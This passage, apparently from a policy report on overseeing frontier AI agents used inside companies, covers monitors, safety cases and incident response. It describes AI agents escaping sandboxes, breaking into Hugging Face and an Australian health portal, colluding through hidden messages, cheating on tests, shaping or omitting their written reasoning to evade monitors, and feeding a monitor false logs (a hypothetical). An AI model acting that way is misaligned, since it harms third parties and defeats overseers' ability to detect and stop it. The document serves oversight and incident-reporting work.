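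The monitoring systems had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. In a separate exercise, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that the models of the time would find it very hard to beat the monitors, because those models needed to reason in writing to do anything difficult.

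In March, a company was therefore protected largely by two model weaknesses outside its control, poor stealth and dependence on written reasoning.

The published findings also hide differences between the companies, so a reader cannot tell which one had the weak monitors. Each company could redact private information or leave the project without public notice, and METR avoided inviting comparisons between them. METR stands by its conclusions and reports that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to those conclusions.

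### What a supervisor must be able to show

For any run, the person in charge of supervision should be able to produce:

- the name of the person who owns the run and can respond at any hour
- the authorised scope, in writing, with a date before the run began
- a complete log of commands, results and written reasoning, in a place where the agent can't edit it
- the share of the run that a monitor covered, with an explanation of any gap
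- the date and result of the last test of the stopping procedure
- the results of recent checks on the monitor itself.

Ownership matters most when an alert arrives. Under the arrangement OpenAI described in July, the monitor alerts the user, who can examine the session and let it continue. The user knows the task best, but she also wants the result, and she is probably asleep if the alert comes at night. For Astra, OpenAI also pages staff who can stop the work, and the most urgent alerts go to its security team. A company should alert both the user and staff with the power to stop the work, and keep the session paused until someone responds.

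Complete logs let the company calculate what share of AI-made changes people review and how long agents run without human direction. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends reporting both figures. Such disclosures could reveal new uses of AI to competitors, which is a reason to send some only to a regulator.

A stopping procedure can fail because an agent may have already started other programs before its session ends. In one of OpenAI's simulated tests, a user asked Astra to set up a helper that would run every hour, and Astra gave it broader permissions than the job required, without asking. Ending Astra's session would not necessarily stop such a helper. To test the procedure properly, a company would have a harmless agent start several jobs and schedule another for later, then use the procedure and count what is still running an hour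 afterwards.

Companies also need to test their monitors. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that OpenAI described in October how it tests its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them. If a monitor catches all of 100 planted incidents, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. To show a miss rate below 1%, a company would need about 300 planted incidents without a miss, and the result would apply only to incidents like those it had planted.

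### Written reasoning that is harder to monitor

Current models usually reason through a problem in text, called the chain of thought, before acting. A monitor that reads this text can sometimes detect what a model plans to do before it acts. This is especially useful for catching sandbagging, because deliberate failure can look the same as honest failure when judged by behavior alone.

OpenAI found that its monitors could learn substantially less from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than from that of earlier models. This was mostly because Astra's reasoning was shorter, so it often left out evidence the monitor needed and was sometimes almost empty. Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

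Astra also has more control over its written reasoning than earlier models. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an arbitrary rule about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to leave out anything incriminating.

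There are reasons not to overstate the danger. The most worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. A specialised monitor caught almost all of Astra's sabotage attempts when it could read both the reasoning and the actions. But Astra had some success against the regular monitoring system, which did not give some of the sabotage the top priority that pages the security team.

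OpenAI's main reassurance is that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own staff in simulation, and its monitor flagged Astra for serious misaligned actions 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. These are actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. But if Astra's behaviour is harder to monitor, some of the apparent improvement could be due to actions the monitor missed.

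In 9.6% of these tasks, Astra also wrote that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor. OpenAI removed those cases and found a similar improvement. However, OpenAI could remove only the cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion, and Astra writes down less than its predecessor. Astra may well be better behaved, but these figures are weaker evidence of that than they first appear.

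The cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning is uncertain. OpenAI is quite confident that it is not the model's looped Transformer design, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes several safety experts who fear that other companies will copy and extend this design until nobody can read how their models reason. Delaney and colleagues count at least two incidents in which Anthropic mistakenly trained models against their own written reasoning, which risks teaching a model to hide its thoughts instead of changing its behaviour. Internal approval should therefore include a review of how the company trained the model, since test scores may not reveal such mistakes.

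In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to check alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. It has promised not to accept further decline past a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. It has not published the limit, so for now only OpenAI can tell when a model reaches it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard, because other developers might not stop at OpenAI's limit even if OpenAI does.

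### Illustration: reading the work of 30,000 agents

If a company runs 30,000 agents around the clock, about as many agents as Anthropic counted on its busiest internal platform in August, they produce 720,000 agent-hours of work a day. At ten minutes per agent-hour, people would need 1,200 hours a day to read 1% of it. Because the agents also work at weekends, the company would need 210 reviewers working 40-hour weeks to read that 1%, and 21,000 to read everything.

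Reviewers who read single hours picked at random may see only routine steps from a run that went wrong as a whole. They could read complete runs instead. If runs last three days, about 10,000 finish each day and each takes 12 hours to read, so 1,200 hours of reading covers 100 of them. This is still 1%, but reviewers can see where each sequence of actions led.

Even so, they would miss most of the serious cases. If each agent completed one task a day and received serious flags at the rate Astra did in OpenAI's simulation, the company would have about 19 serious cases a day. A random 1% sample would include about one every five days.

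A company of this size has little choice but to rely on an AI monitor, which can read everything. The monitor would send those 19 cases to people. Each case is a full day of an agent's work and takes four hours to read, at ten minutes per agent-hour. Reading all 19 would take 76 hours, or about ten reviewers. But in the same simulation, OpenAI's monitor also gave lower-severity flags to 13.62% of Astra's tasks. If this company's agents were flagged at the same rate, it would get about 4,100 of these flags a day, and reading those tasks in full would take more than 2,000 reviewers. Most companies would probably read only a few, so a serious case that the monitor wrongly ranked as minor might never reach a person. Astra also had some success against the ranking in OpenAI's regular system.

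AI monitors can share blind spots with the models they watch. According to Kumari, Anthropic has warned that AI judges may overlook harmful information or favour models from their own developer. Human reviewers should therefore read random samples of minor flags and of complete runs that the monitor passed as clean, as well as the most serious flags. These samples are too small to catch most incidents, but they let the company estimate how often its monitor is wrong without relying on the monitor itself.

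If the estimate is bad, the company can narrow the agents' permissions so that a missed incident does less damage, or run fewer agents. With 6,000 agents instead of 30,000, the same 150 reviewers could read 5% of the work.

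## Writing the argument that the risk is acceptable

A board that must approve internal use needs a reason to believe the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case sets out that reason in writing. It states a claim, for example that an agent will not damage anything outside its sandbox, and describes the setting in which the claim holds, including the users and permissions. It then presents the evidence, explains why it supports the claim, and lists the doubts that remain.

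A list of test results supplies evidence but not the argument that the risk is acceptable. Suppose a company reports that its research agent had 200 chances to commit sabotage in tests and took none. The board still doesn't know whether the tests resembled the agent's real work, whether the agent could tell it was being tested, or whether the tested version had the same permissions as the one staff will use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found this gap in a published example, where the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument to connect the two.

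### An idea from older industries

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the method later spread to fields such as healthcare and high-rise building. Buhl and colleagues helped bring it to AI with *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They argue that frontier developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it does not pose an unacceptable risk. The UK's AI Security Institute also made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

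Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out most of the method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system. They list the hazards first, decide how to reduce each one, and build the argument from those decisions. AI safety cases mostly begin when a finished model is waiting for approval, and their main argument is that testers found nothing dangerous. The safety case for an aircraft, by comparison, includes test flights without a crash but also relies on engineering choices made throughout its development.

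Developers of a language model might choose early on to remove weapons-related material from the training text. They might also ask, before building a new kind of network, whether people will still be able to read the model's reasoning.

The criticism matters because AI researchers usually justify safety cases by citing their record in other industries, and that record supports using them for AI only if the methods behind it carry over. However, the criticism is slightly unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who count design and training as part of development and briefly discuss the later stages of a system's life. Aircraft engineers can also calculate from a design how much load a wing will bear, whereas no one can yet work out from a training plan how the finished model will behave, so AI developers have to rely more on tests. They could still record their early decisions and the hazards that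 each was meant to reduce.

A second danger is what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision that managers have already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That is true of a good case, but the company that writes the case usually wants to use the model, so it still has an incentive to write a favourable one. The company can partly reduce this problem by writing down in advance which observations would make it withdraw the case.

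### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier reinforcement-learning runs continue. The cases would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. This would move the safety argument from release to training, when a model with tools can already do damage.

Each of the three parts deals with a different failure. The part on alignment training would have to explain which behaviour the run rewards and why that should not produce a model that cheats or oversteps its scope. The part on containment would assume that the training had gone wrong and show what the model could reach. The part on monitoring would show who would notice a problem and how quickly they could stop the run.

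A reinforcement-learning run changes the model as it goes, so a case that was sound in the first week may be wrong by the fourth. A company could renew the case at fixed milestones, such as each time the model gains a set number of points on a coding benchmark. The containment and monitoring parts would be fairly easy to renew, because testers can attack a sandbox or plant an incident and see what happens. The alignment training part would be much harder, because most of the evidence would come from the model's behaviour in tests, and the same run may be making the model better at recognising tests.

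The effect of such a rule would also depend on who could reject a case. If the team that wanted the run to continue both wrote and accepted the case, the rule would probably produce paperwork without making the run safer.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the nearest thing to a regular, published safety case for the internal use of AI models. Under its policy since February 2026, the company issues one every three to six months. thezvi lists the required contents in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, including threat models, evidence, safeguards, risk analyses and reviews of past decisions. The reports assess both the absolute risk from Anthropic's models and the risk they add to a world where other companies have similar models. The distinction matters because a company's models could pose a serious absolute risk even if it describes their added risk as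 small.

Anthropic published its second report, the 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August, with a cut-off of 15 July. It covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. thezvi finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the core threats.

Anthropic also admits to problems in the report that it did not have to disclose. Agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions in one case, and in another Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, highlights an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. These admissions make the report more useful than a purely defensive one.

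Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as low, based on a benchmark score and a judgement about speed. Its internal Model 2 scored 62.8% on the company's benchmark for fully replacing researchers, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5 but well short of the relevant level of about 85%. Benzinga reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. This judgement was the weaker part of the argument, since Anthropic's best task tests had saturated.

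On misalignment, Anthropic raised its rating from very low to low. It is also the only one of the three threats for which the report sets out a formal argument, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, explains. Anthropic divides the risk into kinds of misalignment and estimates each as

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

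The first kind is misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, and the others are unknown. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour in so many situations that training or testing should reveal it, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic makes eight claims about these kinds of misalignment. The table lists each claim with thezvi's assessment of it.

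| Anthropic's claim | thezvi's assessment |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Probably true for now, but the evidence comes from tests that a covert model might recognise |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Reasonable if only catastrophic harm counts |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Probably true, though test recognition weakens the evidence more than Anthropic allows |
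| 4. Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | Probably true, but the argument is mostly that past experience suggests it |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Doubtful, especially for a model that copies itself out of the company |
| 6. They are somewhat likely to do so for unknown pervasive misalignment | Wrong, because misalignment that nobody detected is unlikely to have been mitigated |
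| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Wrong, because ruling out eight listed dangers does not rule out the rest |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Prevents the overall rating from falling below low |

The argument depends far more on the first claim than on the others. Anthropic concedes that if models did have strong covert capabilities, many of the later claims would also fail. Multiplying the probabilities therefore offers less assurance than it seems to, because one hidden ability could both make misalignment more likely to go unnoticed and defeat the safeguards against it. Together, Anthropic's claims implied a "very low" risk, but it rated the risk "low" because its uncertainty had grown. thezvi agrees with the final rating but disputes much of the reasoning behind it.

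Claim 5 relies partly on Anthropic noticing when its models misbehave, and there is reason to doubt that it always does. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where models in cybersecurity tests had reached the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. The company found a fourth break-in among them in August, while assembling records for METR. It had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic's February assessments of that model could not have taken it into account.

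Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases of similar or worse severity. This is much better evidence than the first search provided. But it came seven months after the incident, and a safety case that depends on detecting misbehavior as it happens needs the evidence sooner.

### METR's reviews

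Reviewers have usually accepted Anthropic's conclusions more readily than its arguments. METR and an internal team reviewed the company's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk. According to Anthropic, both endorsed the report's assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of its arguments and evidence.

For a later review of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw the unredacted text and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised one it received on 3 March, so Anthropic was changing the report during the review.

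METR was more critical of the automated-research section of the February 2026 Risk Report. That section concluded that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research, and METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Besides the staff survey's other weaknesses, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A larger problem was that the argument focused on whether AI could fully automate research and overlooked the possibility that it could speed research up substantially before then. Even perfect evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher would not have ruled out danger from faster research.

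METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It recommended that Anthropic also report evidence that would give earlier warning. METR also published a second review, covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

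The August misalignment argument got a lighter check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. thezvi sums up their October review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change during the company's checks. A review based on the report alone can more easily find gaps in the reasoning than facts Anthropic left out.

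METR's November review of the automated-research section drew on much more private data. METR found the risk from the July models low even though they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. The two findings are consistent, because an early warning should come before the danger. But they cast doubt on one premise of Anthropic's August case, that AI had not yet doubled its pace, even though the case's conclusion held.

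In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepts that the company's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but the secrecy leaves readers of METR's work on acceleration in much the same position as METR was with the February report, because the published evidence cannot establish the conclusion by itself. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that METR's account "is missing too much".

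A safety case has to show when its conclusion would change, even if reviewers keep agreeing with the company's conclusions. If the February argument ignored acceleration and still reached the right conclusion, that was because Opus 4.6 was not capable enough for the omission to matter. The same argument could reach the same reassuring conclusion about a stronger model for which it was false.

### When models recognise tests

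An alignment test typically gives a model a made-up chance to misbehave, such as by planting a flaw in another model's training code. If the model recognises the test, its good behaviour may show only how it acts under observation. In OpenAI's simulated staff tasks, GPT-6 Astra mentioned that it might be in a test more than three times as often as its predecessor did, and OpenAI could count only the suspicions the models wrote down.

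In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, but it argues that such recognition only partly undermines its alignment assessment. thezvi replies that recognition undermines the assessment far more in the case that matters, when a model has dangerous aims, because that model has a reason to behave differently if it suspects a test, while a well-behaved model would act the same either way.

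A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a company initially believes there is a 5% chance that its model has a dangerous hidden tendency. A model with this tendency would misbehave in 5% of test scenarios if it did not recognise them as tests, and never if it did. A safe model would never misbehave. The company runs 100 scenarios and sees no misbehaviour.

| Share of tests the dangerous model recognises | Chance that it passes all 100 | Remaining suspicion after a clean result |
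|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 61% | 3.1% |
| All | 100% | 5% |

A clean result is strong evidence of safety if a dangerous model would not recognise the tests. If it would recognise nine in ten, the company has learned very little, and running more tests of the same kind may not help much if they all share the feature that made the first ones recognisable.

Realistic tests help, and replays of real tasks are more convincing than invented dramatic scenarios. thezvi also sees value in small-scale internal use, with proper monitoring, where the model does real work.

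A model may do real damage if it mistakes the real world for a test. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected Claude to the open internet. A safety case should therefore not assume that a model is safe to use because it behaves aggressively only in what it believes are simulations.

### A safety case for a three-day run

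The company in the weekend example wants to let its system run AI experiments from Friday evening to Monday evening. The company's top claim could be that the system will cause serious harm outside its sandbox in fewer than one run in 10,000. This claim would apply to one version of the model, with read access to the team's results, write access to one folder, a fixed amount of processor time and no internet connection.

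Testing that claim directly would take about 30,000 three-day runs without a serious incident. The company can instead split it into three supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The system seriously attempts to leave its authorised scope in at most 1 run in 100 | 300 three-day test runs on copies of real projects, with no serious attempt | A serious attempt in real use, or more attempts when testers remove signs of a test |
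| At most 1 attempt in 20 gets out of the sandbox | 60 varied escape attempts by testers with the system's permissions, all unsuccessful; hourly checks that no outside server is reachable | Any outside connection, or any changed file outside the permitted folder |
| Staff fail to stop at most 1 escape in 20 before it does serious harm | 60 planted incidents, some on Sunday night, all stopped within 15 minutes | A planted incident that lasts longer, a gap in the log, or a process that survives the stopping procedure |

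The figures in the first column are roughly the highest failure rates consistent, at 95% confidence, with tests that found no failures. The argument is that serious harm requires all three protections to fail, so the risk is at most about 1/100 × 1/20 × 1/20, or one run in 40,000. This meets the top claim with some margin.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose the monitor's logs are on the same machine as the sandbox, and a system that escapes can edit them half the time. Staff would then miss about one escape in two, which raises the risk to one run in 4,000, and the top claim fails. Moving the logs to a separate machine would strengthen the safety case more than another hundred tests would. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to record design decisions like this.

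Test recognition could raise the risk estimate just as much. If a badly behaved system would recognise nine in ten of the 300 test runs, only about 30 are informative. The highest attempt rate that fits the evidence then rises to about one run in ten, and the overall risk is again one in 4,000. The company would need more realistic tests or a stronger sandbox before it could approve the run.

One serious attempt in real use should suspend the case, even though it would not prove that the true rate was above 1 in 100. It would show that the system can do something that 300 test runs did not reveal, and the company would have to find out why before the next weekend.

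Two doubts remain even if every figure is correct. Some harms, such as copying model weights to an outside server, take less than 15 minutes, so the company should keep the weights out of the system's reach and not count on staff to intervene in time. The case also covers only what happens during the run, so any training recipe in Monday's report needs a separate review before anyone uses it.

The approval should also lapse if the company lengthens the run, because none of the 300 test runs went past the third day.

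## Responding when a system exceeds its authority

Even a careful safety case can be wrong, and a system may act outside its authorised scope despite it. The developer's response then has seven steps:

1. Stop the system.
2. Preserve the records of what it did.
3. Find out whom it affected.
4. Notify them.
5. Report to the authorities.
6. Find the cause.
7. Set conditions for restarting.

Some steps overlap, since a developer can warn one victim while still looking for others. But it should copy the records before cleaning anything up, because they may be the only evidence of whose systems the agents entered.

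### Three incidents from 2026

In July, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the answers to their test tasks. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release.

The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Hamit (2026) explains in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the worst case involved a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude reached that company's database, which held several hundred rows of live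 data.

The third case began in June, when an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three organisations | Medicare portal |
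|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | April onwards | 19 June, Australian time |
| Discovery by the developer | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 24 July | By 12 August |
| Notification | 20 July | 27 July; one organisation still not reached on 30 July | 10 September |
| Publication | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | 30 July | Australian government on 24 September |
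| Longest gap from event to notification | 9 days | About three months | 83 days |

OpenAI notified Hugging Face about a day after its own alert. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that by then Hugging Face had caught the attack, published a notice and gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

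OpenAI had missed better chances to act. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to similar activity, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. The leaders did not realize how significant the messages were. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response.

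Anthropic had the evidence but did not look at it until two days after OpenAI's disclosure, when it started a review that found all three incidents within a day. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects that nothing in the company's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The speed of the search supports that complaint, because the records of the first incident had existed since April.

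In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the access for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia.

### Stopping the system and preserving the records

Before July, OpenAI's responders could let a suspicious run continue unless they saw a reason to stop it. Now, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of receiving it that it is a false alarm. The company aims to send these alerts within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a problem.

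That is a better rule, but an hour may still be too long. On 11 July, the agents were sharing live credentials with one another 26 minutes after they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI is working on tools that stop a test if nobody responds, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. A developer that already has a reliable monitor could pause the run first and let people decide whether to restart it. False alarms would waste some computing time, but that is usually less harmful than a break-in.

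A model may still be running elsewhere after a developer stops one run. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Three days later, staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models. They then found another version and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. A developer therefore needs a current list of where each model is running, including experimental copies.

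The developer also needs to cancel every credential the agents could have seen. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Shutting down the original agents would not have prevented this.

Responders at OpenAI preserved the agents' files, which helped them identify Hugging Face as the victim. The agents had been storing material in an outside account, and the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had saved from it. When they contacted Hugging Face, the company confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. If the responders had deleted the files, the two companies might have taken much longer to realise they were investigating the same attack.

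### Finding and notifying the people affected

Victims often cannot detect these incidents themselves. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare access might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The developer has to search its logs even when nobody has complained, because they may be the only way to find such incidents.

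Reviewing such incidents is expensive at the scale of a frontier company. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review and using about 7,000 processors to work through some 50 petabytes of data. The company has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the review covers tests as far back as November 2025.

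OpenAI also sent its Medicare notice through a poor channel. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents that a minister released in November. OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the agent got in. The prime minister's office heard about it four days later. Australia's own procedures caused part of this delay, but a phone call to the agency's security team would probably have shortened it.

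Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", and promised immediate notice in future. Informing with partial information is clearly right for the first warning. The victim needs to know which system the agent entered, when, and how to reach someone at the developer who can answer questions. An exact account of the files can come later. Late notice also delays the victim's own legal duties, because EU data-protection law gives an organisation 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach of personal data to report it.

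Deciding when to publish is harder. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the incident before they were ready, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A victim needs time to fix a weakness before attackers learn of it. But if the victim can block publication indefinitely, other organisations with the same weakness may never check for it. The developer could instead offer a fixed date and postpone it only if the victim shows that publishing would create a specific danger.

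### Reporting to the authorities

A developer may owe a report to a regulator as well as a warning to the victim. California's SB 53 requires one after a "critical safety incident", and New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
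- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The EU's AI Act requires a provider to report a "serious incident" without undue delay. The Code of Practice gives the companies that follow it two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

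Suppose that by February 2027 the company in the weekend example sells its research model in Europe and follows the Code. On Sunday 7 February, during an ordinary experiment, the system sends its monitor false logs, leaves its sandbox and copies files from a hospital's appointment server. At 9 a.m. on Monday, an engineer compares the logs with network records and discovers what happened. Nobody has been harmed, and the hospital is working normally. The company concludes that the deception demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

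| Deadline | Rule | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 February, 9 a.m. | California, 24 hours | To a suitable authority, such as the police, but only if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Thursday 11 February, 9 a.m. | New York, 72 hours | To the new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Saturday 13 February | EU Code, 5 days | First report to the Commission's AI Office, if the breach is serious |
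| Tuesday 23 February | California, 15 days | To the Office of Emergency Services |
| Saturday 13 March | EU Code, every four weeks while the incident is unresolved | Update, if the first report went in on its deadline |
| 60 days after the incident is over | EU Code | Final report |

The company should record when it learned each fact, because the three reporting periods are triggered by different events. California's begins when the developer discovers the critical safety incident. New York's can begin once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred, and the Code's begins when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A company that spent a week debating whether the deception was serious enough might argue that California's 15 days had not started, but the same argument would be much weaker in New York.

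Small changes to the story remove the duty altogether.

| Event | California and New York | EU Code, if it covers the model |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox blocks an escape attempt, and no injury follows | No report, unless the attempt involved the kind of deception described above | Probably no report |
| An agent breaks into another company's server without deceiving its developer or causing injury | No report, unless the harm is on a catastrophic scale | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious |
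| A thief copies the model's weights, but no injury follows | Probably no report | Report within 5 days |
| An agent hides its actions from its monitor but stays inside the sandbox | Report only if this demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk | Probably no report |
| An agent's actions injure someone | Report | Report within 15 days if the harm to health is serious |

If the model were used only for internal research, the last column might not apply at all, for the same reasons that the EU's other duties are uncertain.

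The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents probably belong in the second row. Neither caused a reported injury or anything near $1 billion in damage, and it would be hard to show that the agents met the test for deceiving OpenAI. On that reading, SB 53 did not require a report of either incident, and New York's law was not yet in force. The warning signs of May and June were even further from the reporting threshold, although they were the events a regulator could have used to prevent the attack.

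A large developer's systems could have thousands of commands blocked each day, which is a good reason for lawmakers not to require a separate report of each one. California and New York already receive summaries of developers' assessments of the risks from using their models internally. A developer could include in these summaries the number of escape attempts in each period, how many its sandbox blocked, and short accounts of the worst attempts. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

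### Finding the cause

Investigators have to explain why the system acted as it did and why nothing stopped it. At OpenAI, the test itself was part of the cause. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and an earlier training run had reinforced similar kinds of cheating. Many agents already had the correct answer but carried on because they had read a public version of the scoring code and wrongly concluded that OpenAI would also check their method.

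The agents also influenced one another. One agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Some agents in the same environment refused to take part.

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It reports that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so they may not work as well against a different kind of attack.

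Anthropic called its incidents closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because the models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access. This explains how they reached real systems, but it does not fully explain what they did there. One model continued after concluding that its target was probably real, while another stopped when it reached that conclusion. Fixing the connection would prevent a repeat of the accident, but it would not change how the first model responds to evidence that it is doing harm.

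Anthropic has since tested newer models in a simulated copy of one incident. It reports that they took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still "at concerning rates". In every case the model had first stated that its environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the test does not show what it would do on a real system.

### The pauses and their restart conditions

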